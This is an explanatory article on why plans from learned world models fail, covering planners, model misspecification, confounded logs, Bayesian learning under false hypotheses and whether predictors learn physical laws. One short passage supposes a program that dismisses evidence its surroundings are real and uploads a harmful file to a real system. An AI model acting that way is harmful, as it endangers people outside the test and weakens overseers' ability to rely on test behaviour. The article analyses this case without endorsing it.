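# Model error in learned planners: why plans can fail when an agent's model is not the true dynamics

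## Planning with a model learned from observation

In model-based planning, a program tries out candidate actions inside a model of its surroundings and carries out the ones whose predicted results score best. In many current systems, the program fits this model to recorded observations, such as camera images of a robot arm paired with the commands that moved it, rather than having someone write it by hand. Researchers call the result a learned model or a world model. A robot can test a bad action inside a model without breaking anything. Planning with a model can also reduce the real experience a system needs. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that PlaNet, a 2019 system that planned from camera images, needed one-fiftieth as much experience as methods that use no model. But the model only approximates the world, so a plan that works in the model may fail in the world.

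### The decision problem

Suppose a wheeled robot is driving towards a wall and has to stop before it gets there. Its *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, which here means its speed and its distance from the wall. An *action* is anything the robot can choose, such as how fast to approach. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The designer decides how to calculate the reward, perhaps giving a point for each metre per second of speed and a heavy penalty for a collision.

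The *transition model*, written T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The *true dynamics* are the rule that the real environment follows, and a learned model is an estimate of that rule. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, transitions, a starting state and a discount factor, which is explained below. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

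The simplest way to learn T is to count. The estimated probability of s′ is the number of times s′ followed action a in state s, divided by the number of times the agent took a in s (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*). If the robot braked ten times on a wet floor and skidded three times, the estimate for skidding is 0.3. Counting doesn't work well for quantities like speed, because no two runs are exactly alike. For these, researchers fit a function, usually a neural network, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a *rollout*, a predicted future of any length. Many recent models compress each image into a *latent state*, a shorter list of numbers, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image.

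A planner also needs to weigh rewards now against rewards later. The usual device is a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks each later reward, so that the planner maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ is below 1, the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the *effective horizon*, and it is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter much. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of a program that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95. Its effective horizon is 20 steps, or two seconds. At γ = 0.997 it is 333 steps. The effective horizon can be far longer than any single rollout, because a planner can stop predicting early and add an estimate of the reward still to come.

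So far the robot has known its state, but usually it has only *observations*, such as a camera frame or a range reading, which can be noisy or incomplete. It then has to plan from a *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) gives the standard form, which adds an observation function Z(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. After each step the agent uses T to predict the probability of each new state from its old belief, multiplies each probability by Z for what it observed, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a wall in fog is equally likely to be 3 or 5 metres away, and a sensor reads "near" 80% of the time at 3 metres and 20% of the time at 5. One "near" reading raises the probability of 3 metres from 0.5 to 0.8.

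A belief can also cover how the world works, such as how well the tyres grip the floor. The same Bayesian arithmetic applies, with the unknown grip in place of the unknown position. Exact beliefs take too much computation in all but small problems, so most systems approximate them with the last few camera frames or a network's running summary of the past.

### Three ways to use the model

The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) finds a plan by repeated sampling. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) gives the full algorithm. The planner draws N sequences of H actions from a normal distribution, runs each through the learned model, and scores it by half the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. It then sets the distribution's mean and spread to match those of the K sequences with the lowest scores, and draws again. After some rounds, the samples cluster around one plan. *Platonic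 Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), for example, uses 50 sequences per draw, 30 rounds, and plans of 5 to 25 steps. CEM uses only the model's predictions for the sequences it draws, which can include actions unlike any in the recorded data.

*Tree search* suits problems with a short menu of actions. The present state is the root, each action is a branch, and each predicted result is a new node with branches of its own. Checking everything soon becomes hopeless: five actions and ten steps already make nearly ten million sequences. Monte Carlo tree search therefore spends its effort unevenly. From each node it follows the action with the highest value of

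Q(s,a) + c·√(log N(s) / N(s,a)),

where Q is the average result of that action so far, N(s) and N(s,a) count the visits to the node and to the branch, and c sets the taste for exploring. The second term is large for neglected branches, so the search returns to them now and then. On reaching a new node it estimates how good that position is, passes the estimate back up the path to update the averages, and starts again from the root. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, searches this way using the exact rules of the game. Its successor MuZero runs the same kind of search over a model that it has learned.

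The remaining approach does most of its computation before the agent has to act. It trains a *policy*, a rule that maps states to actions, on imagined experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes Dreamer, which fits a model to recorded experience, then lets the policy act inside the model for 16 steps from a recorded moment. A separate network, the critic, estimates the reward beyond that point, out to the effective horizon of 333 steps given by γ = 0.997. Training then makes actions more likely if they led to better predicted returns. In the real environment, Dreamer applies the policy without lookahead.

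Dreamer keeps collecting real experience as it learns, but its successor, Dreamer 4, learns only from recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. First the model learned to predict the video, then the policy learned to imitate the players, and finally the policy practised inside the model. The finished agent mined diamonds in 0.7% of its hour-long test episodes. This rate is low, but an experienced human needs about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond, and no earlier agent had managed it from recordings alone.

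Planners that search at the moment of acting usually execute only the first action or the first few, observe the resulting state, and plan again from there. Engineers call this receding-horizon or model predictive control. *DexLatentWorld* (2026), a recent system for robot hands and grippers, pairs CEM with this loop. Each new observation replaces a predicted state with a measured one, so replanning corrects some of the model's errors, provided the agent can still take a useful action when the error appears.

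### A robot that learned to brake at low speed

The wall-stopping robot drives up to a line 3 metres from the wall and then brakes as hard as it can. Its true stopping distance is v²/10 metres, where v is its speed in metres per second. Out of caution, its builders have tested it only at 1, 2 and 3 m/s, and measured stopping distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 metres. They fit a straight line by least squares and get 0.4v − 0.33.

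| Speed (m/s) | True distance (m) | Predicted distance (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.47 | +0.07 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | −0.83 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 2.87 | −3.53 |

The model fits the recorded runs well, with a largest error of 7 centimetres. A builder who checked it only against those runs would have no reason to worry.

A planner now chooses the approach speed, in whole numbers from 1 to 8 m/s. It earns one point for each metre per second of speed and loses 100 points for a collision. The model predicts a stopping distance under 3 metres for all eight speeds, so the planner picks the fastest, 8 m/s, with a predicted stop at 2.9 metres. The robot actually needs 6.4 metres and hits the wall at about 5.8 m/s. Replanning doesn't help, because the brakes are already fully on by the time the braking looks wrong. The best choice was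 5 m/s, which needs 2.5 metres.

The reward for speed pushed the choice towards the speeds at which the line's predictions were most optimistic, so bad luck had little to do with the result. Planners in general tend to favour actions for which their model is too optimistic.

### Four sources of failure

The same robot could hit the same wall for quite different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

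One is a *wrong starting state*. Suppose the planner has the exact rule for braking distance, v²/10, but the range sensor overestimates the distance to the wall, which is really 2 metres past the braking line. The planner picks 5 m/s. The robot needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall. The fix is a better sensor, or a belief that allows for sensor error.

*Too little data* can make a model wrong even when its equation has the right form. If the builders fit a curve, a + bv + cv², three perfectly measured runs are enough to recover v²/10 exactly. But if the middle run is measured as 0.5 metres instead of 0.4, the three points lie on a straight line and the fit sets c to zero. The prediction at 8 m/s is then 2.9 metres again, so a ten-centimetre measurement error at low speed has produced a prediction error of 3.5 metres. More runs would correct this, and fast runs would correct it soonest.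 Moerland and colleagues show the same effect with a more flexible method. After three observations the fitted curve is clearly wrong away from the data, and after ten it mostly matches the truth. They distinguish this uncertainty from randomness in the environment, such as a floor that is sometimes slippery, which no amount of data removes.

A *wrong form of equation*, or structural error, remains however much data the agent collects. Even with perfect measurements at every whole speed from 1 to 8 m/s, the best straight line for the robot's stopping distance becomes 0.9v − 1.5. It still falls 0.7 metres short at 8 m/s, and it gives a negative distance at 1 m/s. Repeating the runs a thousand times would not remove these errors, because a straight line cannot fit a curve. Neural networks can fit curves, but *Reinforcement Learning* still treats a model that cannot represent the true world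 as the normal case. It adds that a network of limited capacity may use that capacity on the wrong things, getting a large static background right and a small moving object wrong, because the background covers more pixels.

The original crash had both of these last two causes, and fixing either one would have prevented it, so neither can be singled out as the one to blame. The line fitted to all eight speeds predicts 3.0 metres at 5 m/s and 3.9 at 6, so the planner would have chosen 5. The correct curve fitted to the three slow runs leads to the same choice.

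Finally, the *planner* can fail even when nothing is wrong with the model. It may score plans badly. If the collision penalty is cut from 100 points to 2, crashing at 8 m/s (6 points) beats stopping safely from 5 m/s (5 points). The planner may also search badly. In *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026) held one learned model fixed and varied only how much CEM searched, on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. CEM solved 46 of 50 problems with 300 sequences and 30 rounds, but none with 30 sequences and 5 rounds, a failure that might well have been blamed on the model if it had been the only result.

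Gao and colleagues then tested the planners on a real robot arm that pushes a cube across a table. CEM solved 23 of 30 problems, while a tree search refined by a short run of CEM solved 29. Most of the difference came from problems where the arm has to move around the cube before pushing it. The cube does not move during this detour, so the score does not improve and cannot guide CEM's search. They identify the goal score as the weakest part of their system.

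Even with a perfect model and an exhaustive search, a planner can choose the wrong action if it compares only fixed sequences of actions. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example. Going down gives a certain reward of 20. Going up leads at random to one of two places, each with one follow-up move that gives 30 and another that gives nothing, and the better move differs between the two places. Any fixed sequence that begins with "up" averages 15, so the planner goes down. An agent that planned to choose its second move after seeing where it had landed would go up and get 30 every time.

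When a planner scores plans by their distance to the goal in latent states, the model affects how outcomes are scored as well as which outcomes are predicted. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, compared such models on three simulated tasks and found that how clearly an action's effect showed up in the latent states was a better guide to planning success than prediction error.

The clean way to separate these causes is to replace one part at a time with its true version and check whether the plan then works. Doing this for the dynamics requires knowing them exactly, which is possible only in games and simulators, where the written rules define the environment. AlphaZero, for example, plans with the exact rules of chess. But nobody has an exact formula for how the cube on the table slides and turns when the arm pushes it, and a physics simulator of the scene would be another approximation.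 The braking robot's v²/10 is exact only because the example stipulates it. The builders of a real robot would have to infer the rule from their test runs.

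## Why observations do not settle the true dynamics

Even many perfectly measured test runs may not determine the true rule. They may omit the actions that matter, or a hidden cause may have affected them. The agent may also be unable to represent the true rule. An agent with the right hypothesis and the right evidence can still give the evidence too little weight.

### Actions nobody has tried

Suppose the braking robot's builders repeat their runs at 1, 2 and 3 m/s a million times with perfect instruments. The true rule, v²/10, fits every run. So does

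v²/10 − (v − 1)(v − 2)(v − 3)/60,

because the second term is zero at all three speeds. At 8 m/s the true rule gives 6.4 metres and this one gives 2.9, so a planner that used it would crash again. Adding the second term instead of subtracting it gives 9.9 metres. Any multiple of that term fits equally well, so the runs are compatible with any stopping distance at 8 m/s.

In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if all models that assign the same probabilities to the data also agree on that quantity. These runs identify the stopping distance at 2 m/s but not at 8 m/s. The problem arises because the data leave out some combinations of state and action, and the agent's hypotheses include rules that differ only there. Removing either condition solves it. A single run at 8 m/s would determine the stopping distance at that speed, but it would destroy the robot if the guess is wrong. The builders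 could instead assume a quadratic rule, as in the earlier curve fit, but some quadratic passes through any three such points, so the runs cannot test that assumption.

Some ambiguities that observations leave unresolved are harmless. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a robot with twice the mass and twice the braking force moves in exactly the same way. An observer can't distinguish the two cases by watching the robot move, but a planner doesn't need to, because every braking command has the same result in both. The ambiguity matters only when the best action depends on which of the remaining hypotheses is true.

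### A hidden cause in the logs

Now suppose the robot learns from the logs of a human driver, and that stopping distance depends on the brakes and the floor:

| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Soft braking | 4 m | 10 m |
| Hard braking | 2 m | 6 m |

The driver can see water on the floor and brakes hard when it is wet and softly when it is dry. The robot's camera cannot detect the water, so the logs contain only how hard the driver braked and how far the robot travelled before stopping. Every soft stop took 4 metres and every hard stop took 6. A model fitted to these logs predicts that soft braking stops the robot in two metres less, although hard braking gives a shorter stop on both wet and dry floors.

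The logs do give the right answer to a question about *observing*: how long were the stops in which the driver braked softly? A planner has to ask about *intervening*: how long will the stop be if the robot brakes softly, whatever the floor? The usual notation for an intervention is do(a), meaning that something outside the system sets the action to a. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, define an environment's dynamics in these terms, as the distribution of the next state once an action has been fixed, and they distinguish it from the pattern of actions that someone happened to take. For the robot, the average distance under an intervention is

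E[distance | do(a)] = Σ P(floor) × E[distance | a, floor],

where the sum runs over dry and wet. If half the floors are wet, soft braking averages 7 metres and hard braking 4. The logs give 4 and 6, and a longer log would give the same wrong numbers with more confidence.

This failure occurs only when the data omit something that affects both the choice of action and its result. If the driver had chosen the brakes by coin toss, the logs would show average stopping distances of 7 metres for soft braking and 4 for hard, even with no record of the floor. A few random choices are not enough to correct the comparison. If the driver does the opposite of usual one time in ten, soft stops average 4.6 metres and hard stops 5.6, so soft braking still looks better.

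Installing a moisture sensor would solve only part of the problem. The original driver never braked hard on a dry floor or softly on a wet one, so two of the table's four cells would stay empty, and the robot would again have to guess the effects of untried actions. If the driver also occasionally did the opposite, the data would fill all four cells.

The robot could also discover the error by driving. If it brakes softly everywhere, its stops average 7 metres instead of the expected 4. With 10 metres of free floor ahead, that difference is a clear warning. Training a model only on recordings, as Dreamer 4 did, provides no such warning during training.

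### When every hypothesis is false

In both of these cases, the agent could have written down the true rule. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that an agent in the real world usually cannot, because it is part of the world and smaller than it. An exact model of the world would have to contain an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself and leave no room for the rest of the world. They add that an agent might know the exact laws of physics and the exact starting conditions, which could be short enough to store, and still be able to compute only a rough version of their consequences.

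*Realizability* is the assumption that the agent's prior, its beliefs before seeing any data, gives the true environment nonzero probability. Game theorists say that such a prior has a *grain of truth*. In games, even a prior that covers many possibilities may lack one, because the environment contains other reasoners. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each try to predict the other by simulating it, each simulation has to include the other player's simulation, so neither ever finishes. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a reasonable prior that gives nonzero probability to what the other players will really do. Demski and Garrabrant describe a general solution called reflective oracles, which avoid the endless simulation by answering at random wherever a definite answer would contradict itself. But agents built this way need unlimited computing power, so a real robot sharing a corridor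 with other robots can't use this solution.

Physical systems without rival reasoners are only slightly easier to model. Shalizi (2009) remarks in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating* that even with very flexible families of models, we rarely know that any member matches the true process exactly.

Bayes' rule still runs when every hypothesis is false. It keeps moving probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the data better. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the agent's belief ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a much wider class of models that belief gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. If q(x) is the true probability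 of an observation x and p(x) is the probability that a hypothesis gives it, the divergence is

Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts than the truth would, on average per observation. When one false hypothesis is closer to the truth by this measure than all the others, the agent settles on it, which is often good enough. The result is worse when several false hypotheses tie for closest.

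Take a fair coin and an agent that allows only two possibilities, 40% heads or 60% heads. Both are equally far from the truth, and the agent starts with equal belief in each. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. After H heads and T tails the odds are therefore

1.5^(H − T) to 1.

The odds depend only on how many more heads than tails the agent has seen, not on the total number of tosses. With 56 heads and 44 tails, the odds are 130 to 1. This is an ordinary result for a hundred tosses of a fair coin, but it leaves the agent more than 99% sure of something false.

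More tosses make this worse. The typical lead grows with the square root of the number of tosses, but a lead of 12 in either direction is always enough for 99% confidence. The chance that the agent is at least 99% sure of one of its two false hypotheses is 27% after 100 tosses, 91% after 10,000 and 99% after a million. If the tossing never stops, the lead also keeps returning to zero and changing direction, so the agent keeps switching between near certainty of 60% and near certainty of 40%. Berk gives an example in which belief likewise never converges.

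The blog post *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) explains the general pattern by splitting the log odds between two models into three parts. The first comes from estimating each model's parameters and stays roughly constant as the number of observations, N, grows. The second is chance variation, which grows like √N. The third is N times the difference between the two models' divergences from the truth. If one model is closer to the truth, the third part eventually outgrows the others and the odds favor that model. If both are equally close, the third part is zero and chance variation determines which model the odds favor.

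When two wrong models are almost equally accurate, it can take an agent a long time to tell which is better. Suppose a coin lands heads 50.5% of the time, and the agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. The 60% hypothesis is slightly closer to the truth. After 10,000 tosses, the expected lead of heads over tails is 100, but chance typically shifts that lead by about 100, so the agent still has about a one-in-six chance of favouring the 40% hypothesis. The agent cannot tell from its confidence whether it has found the better model or been misled by chance.

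An agent convinced that a fair coin has a 60% chance of heads would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and at that price it would lose ten cents a ticket on average. Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this, but it does limit how much worse the agent predicts than its own hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent's total logarithmic prediction loss can exceed that of any one hypothesis by at most the log of one over that hypothesis's prior probability. For the coin this limit is log 2, which is tiny over a million tosses, but both of the agent's hypotheses are wrong, so predicting almost as well as either one doesn't make its predictions accurate.

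They draw the same contrast for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. Its predictions have this kind of guarantee without realizability, but all known results about how well it *acts* assume realizability. Adding a 50% hypothesis would fix the coin agent's problem, but only someone who already suspected the answer would know to add it. Bervoets, Faure and Renou identify a way in which departing from Bayes' rule can benefit a learner whose hypotheses may all be false. Another response is to choose plans that work tolerably under several hypotheses.

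A robot's actions change the data it gets, and therefore which false hypothesis fits best. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for this situation, in which each agent acts optimally given its belief, and its belief includes only the hypotheses that best fit the data its own behaviour helps to produce. Fit is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents' models are correct.

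Suppose, for example, that fast driving polishes the floor and slow driving lets the grip return. The robot skids on 70% of stops while driving fast and on 30% while driving slowly. Its model ignores this effect and assumes a fixed skid rate of either 40% or 60%. If the robot believes the rate is 40%, it drives fast. The extra skids then push its belief towards 60%, so it slows down, and the good stops that follow push its belief back towards 40%. In the Berk–Nash equilibrium, it drives fast half the time and skids on half its stops, so the two false hypotheses fit equally well. Its speed need not settle from one run to the next, though. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, point out that the action of such a learner sometimes never converges. No single stop will show the robot that its model is wrong, because both hypotheses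 allow for skids and good stops.

### Evidence that the agent discounts

An agent can also have the true hypothesis, receive good evidence for it, and still not believe it. Suppose a tester tells a program that it is running in a simulation, where uploading a file affects nobody, whereas in the real world somebody may install the file. The program trusts the tester and starts with odds of 99 to 1 for the simulation. It then sees three independent signs that its surroundings are real, each ten times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. Bayes' rule gives odds of 1,000 to 99 that the surroundings are real, or 91%. But if the program supposes that a good simulation would show much the same signs, and counts each as only twice as likely in the real world, the odds that the surroundings are real are 8 to 99, or 7%.

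Now suppose the tester is wrong because a configuration mistake has connected the program to the internet, and the program uploads a harmful file. Discounting the evidence would only partly explain the upload. If harming a real system is 100 times as bad as finishing a test is good, the program should stop once it assigns a probability above 1% to being in the real world. It should therefore have stopped even at 7%. Since it continued, it must also have given the harm too little weight or failed to consider it.

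### Why competent agents must have a model

The arguments so far start from data and give reasons to doubt the models learned from it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from an agent that succeeds at many long tasks, and proves that the agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to.

Their environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the state in full. The agent receives a goal, which is a chain of subgoals or a choice between several chains, and the *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest chain. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. So δ = 0 means a perfect agent, and δ = 0.1 means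 one that gets at least 90% of the way to perfect on each goal. If p is the true probability of some transition, T(s′ | s, a), then for n above 1 the agent's choices determine an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose that braking on a certain patch of floor causes a skid with probability 0.3. The goal is to brake there ten times, returning to the patch after each stop, and *either* skid at most r times *or* skid more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. Since it cannot change how slippery the patch is, it does best by choosing the more likely one. The chance of more than two skids in ten is 62%, and the chance of more than three is 35%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 2 or less and "at most r" when r is 3 or more. Someone who sees only these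 choices can infer from the switch at 3 that the skid probability is about 0.3. With a hundred stops, the switch comes at 30, which narrows the estimate to within about 0.01. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, and the error bound allows for this.

Deeper goals therefore require a better model. For the skid, with δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.23 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. Yet the recovered model was accurate on average, and its error fell roughly as 1/√n.

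The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If the true chance of a skid is one in a thousand, the permitted error at depth 100 is 0.005, or five times that probability. An agent could treat the skid as impossible and still be competent in the theorem's sense. Builders of many robots most want the model to get these rare accidents right.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that its next step decides without its choices carrying any information about the transition probabilities. To reach a safe state on the next step, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to get there. It makes the same choice whether that action works 60% or 95% of the time.

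This result does not contradict the earlier examples, because it assumes the competence that those agents lack. Suppose the robot that learned from the driver's logs now brakes on floors that vary at random between stops and are wet half the time. It has to bet on whether more than seven of ten soft stops will be within 5 metres. It bets that they will, because every soft stop in the logs took 4 metres, but the chance of this is only about 5%. Because the robot fails this goal badly, the theorem gives no guarantee about its model.

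Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will miss any fixed standard of competence on some sufficiently deep goal. They propose certifying the agent's model one transition at a time, and tested this in a 625-cell maze. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door placed at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at uncertified ones. Issuing a certificate requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so engineers can use the procedure to find where an agent's model agrees with dynamics they already know, but not to discover unknown dynamics.

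### When the agent cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent sees only part of the state, and two papers from early 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the theorem still holds, even for agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations on every goal up to a given depth, so success alone does not reveal the true transition probabilities.

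The two papers define goals differently. Cifuentes defines them in terms of the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Even an agent whose observations are all identical must know the hidden probabilities to bet well. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd, and points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Nayebi's version is closer to the situation of a robot's builders, who often can't see the hidden state either.

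Nayebi instead recovers predictions of the form "if the agent takes these actions, it will observe this with probability p." A yes-or-no bet shows only whether the agent considers an outcome more likely than not, but a series of choices between the outcome and lotteries with different odds shows what probability the agent assigns to it. If an agent prefers betting on the outcome to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% one, it is acting on a probability between the two. Nayebi's result requires the agent to do well only on average over such bets. These predictions are arguably all the model a planner can use if it can act only on its observations.

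Memory has to supply what the current observation leaves out. Yamin and colleagues consider two environments that look the same at some point but require different actions there, such as a dry floor and an icy one that give the same camera image at the braking line. If an agent does well enough in both, its memory must usually differ between them when it reaches that point. "Well enough" means losing less than

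½ργᵀε

compared with the best possible agent. Here ρ is the minimum chance that a good agent reaches the point, T is the latest step at which it gets there, γ is the discount factor and ε is the cost of a wrong action. If the robot always reaches the line by step 10, with γ = 0.95 and a cost of 1, the limit is about 0.3. A robot that loses less than this in both environments must have kept some trace of the floor from earlier in the run, perhaps a wheel that slipped. Yamin and colleagues need extra assumptions before they can recover the transition probabilities from that memory, because an agent can remember that the floor is icy without remembering how icy.

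### From transition probabilities to physical laws

The general-agents theorem guarantees a table that gives the approximate probability of each next state for every state and action. Richens and colleagues say that the agent's behaviour *encodes* this table, and that the agent need not consult it when planning. An agent that had memorised every entry would satisfy the theorem as well as one that had derived them all from a formula.

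A complete table also leaves some causal questions open. Richens and colleagues note that it generally cannot show which of two parts of the state causes the other at the same moment. Nayebi adds that it does not settle *counterfactuals*, questions about what would have happened in the same case under a different action. Suppose soft and hard braking each cause a skid half the time. The stops that skid under soft braking may be ones that would also have skidded under hard braking, or they may all be ones that hard braking would have kept clean. Both possibilities give the same table, and no experiment on the brakes alone can distinguish them, because each stop happens only once.

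The difference between a table and a law is clearest when the environment changes. Suppose the robot's table agrees perfectly with v²/10 at every speed on its home floor. If friction between the tyres and the floor does all the braking, an engineer can derive that rule from the grip of the tyres and the strength of gravity. On the Moon, where gravity is about one-sixth as strong, the same equation gives a stopping distance of about 5.4 metres from 3 m/s, instead of 0.9. The robot couldn't work out this number from its table, and never needed it to succeed at home. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Researchers therefore have to test a network beyond the predictions it trained on to find out whether it has learned a law, as they have done with networks trained on the orbits of planets.

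## Whether accurate predictors have learned physical laws

### Ellipses and forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His rule says where Mars will be next year, but it covers only planets left to themselves. Isaac Newton later gave the force behind the ellipses:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula yields Kepler's ellipses, and it also applies to tides, comets and spacecraft.

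The difference matters to a planner because it considers actions that change the motion. Suppose a spacecraft circles the Sun at Earth's distance, and its planner is considering a burn that would add 10% to its speed. Extrapolating from the craft's past positions gives another lap of the same circle, whereas Newton's law gives a new ellipse that reaches 1.53 times as far from the Sun, about the distance of Mars, and takes 17 months to complete. Predicting where an undisturbed planet will be doesn't require the law, much as people can use a learned weather model without asking whether it contains the equations of the atmosphere.

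### A transformer trained on orbits

A network that predicts orbits well could be computing forces or just extending the curve of past positions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated which it does. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. The transformer learned to predict the next entry in each system's list of positions, recorded at intervals of a week or six months. Language models choose each word from a fixed vocabulary, so the team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and had the network choose a bin.

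The predictions were very accurate on new solar systems. One step ahead, their squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The team devised the *inductive bias probe* to test whether these accurate predictions relied on Newton's law. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in the data in one way rather than another. For example, the braking robot's builders were biased towards straight lines, which was evident in their prediction for 8 m/s.

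In Newtonian mechanics, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small data sets, each with 100 labelled examples. The labels in a set came from a simple linear formula applied to the state, and each set had its own formula. For each set they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the transformer, which means that they briefly continued its training on the new task. All 100 copies then predicted labels for the same unseen orbits. For two orbits x and y, the team measured how alike the predictions were by

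I(x, y) = −average of (m(x) − m(y))²,

where the average runs over the 100 copies m. A value near zero means that the copies kept giving the two orbits similar labels, whatever the formula. An "oracle", a simple model that received the true states, went through the same procedure. If the transformer filled gaps according to Newtonian state, its copies would have treated two orbits alike whenever the oracle did. Instead they often gave similar labels to orbits in very different states, and different labels to orbits in nearly the same state.

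This comparison is somewhat unfair because the oracle receives each planet's mass directly, while the transformer cannot infer it from the positions. A planet's mass cancels out of its own motion, and the simulation ignores the planets' pull on one another. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this objection with an easier version, in which two bodies of comparable mass orbit each other and the fine-tuning data include two labelled points from every orbit, but the match with the oracle was still poor.

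They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. For the eight planets of our solar system, they labelled 1% of the points with the true force, scaled so that the largest force in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. The transformer still predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

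For a larger test, they fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in thousands of two-body systems. They then applied *symbolic regression* to its predictions, which means that a program searched for the formula that best reproduced them, using operations such as addition, multiplication and sines. They repeated the search on five random samples of the predictions:

| Sample | Formula found for the force |
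|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had built a different law for each sample. They may be reading too much into the formulas, and it is safer to conclude that the predictions followed no simple law. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network. A search through formulas always returns something, so if the predictions were erratic, it would probably return a different meaningless formula for each sample.

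A second experiment, on the board game Othello, suggests how a network can predict so well without the full state. The team trained networks on lists of moves, and the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, the board it produced was often wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. Different boards can allow the same moves, and training a network only to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish between them.

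The Othello results also show that a model can score poorly on the probe and still have learned a lot. The trained transformer did worse than an untrained one at keeping different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84, where 1 is perfect), and the two scored the same at treating identical boards alike. Yet when the team fine-tuned both to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

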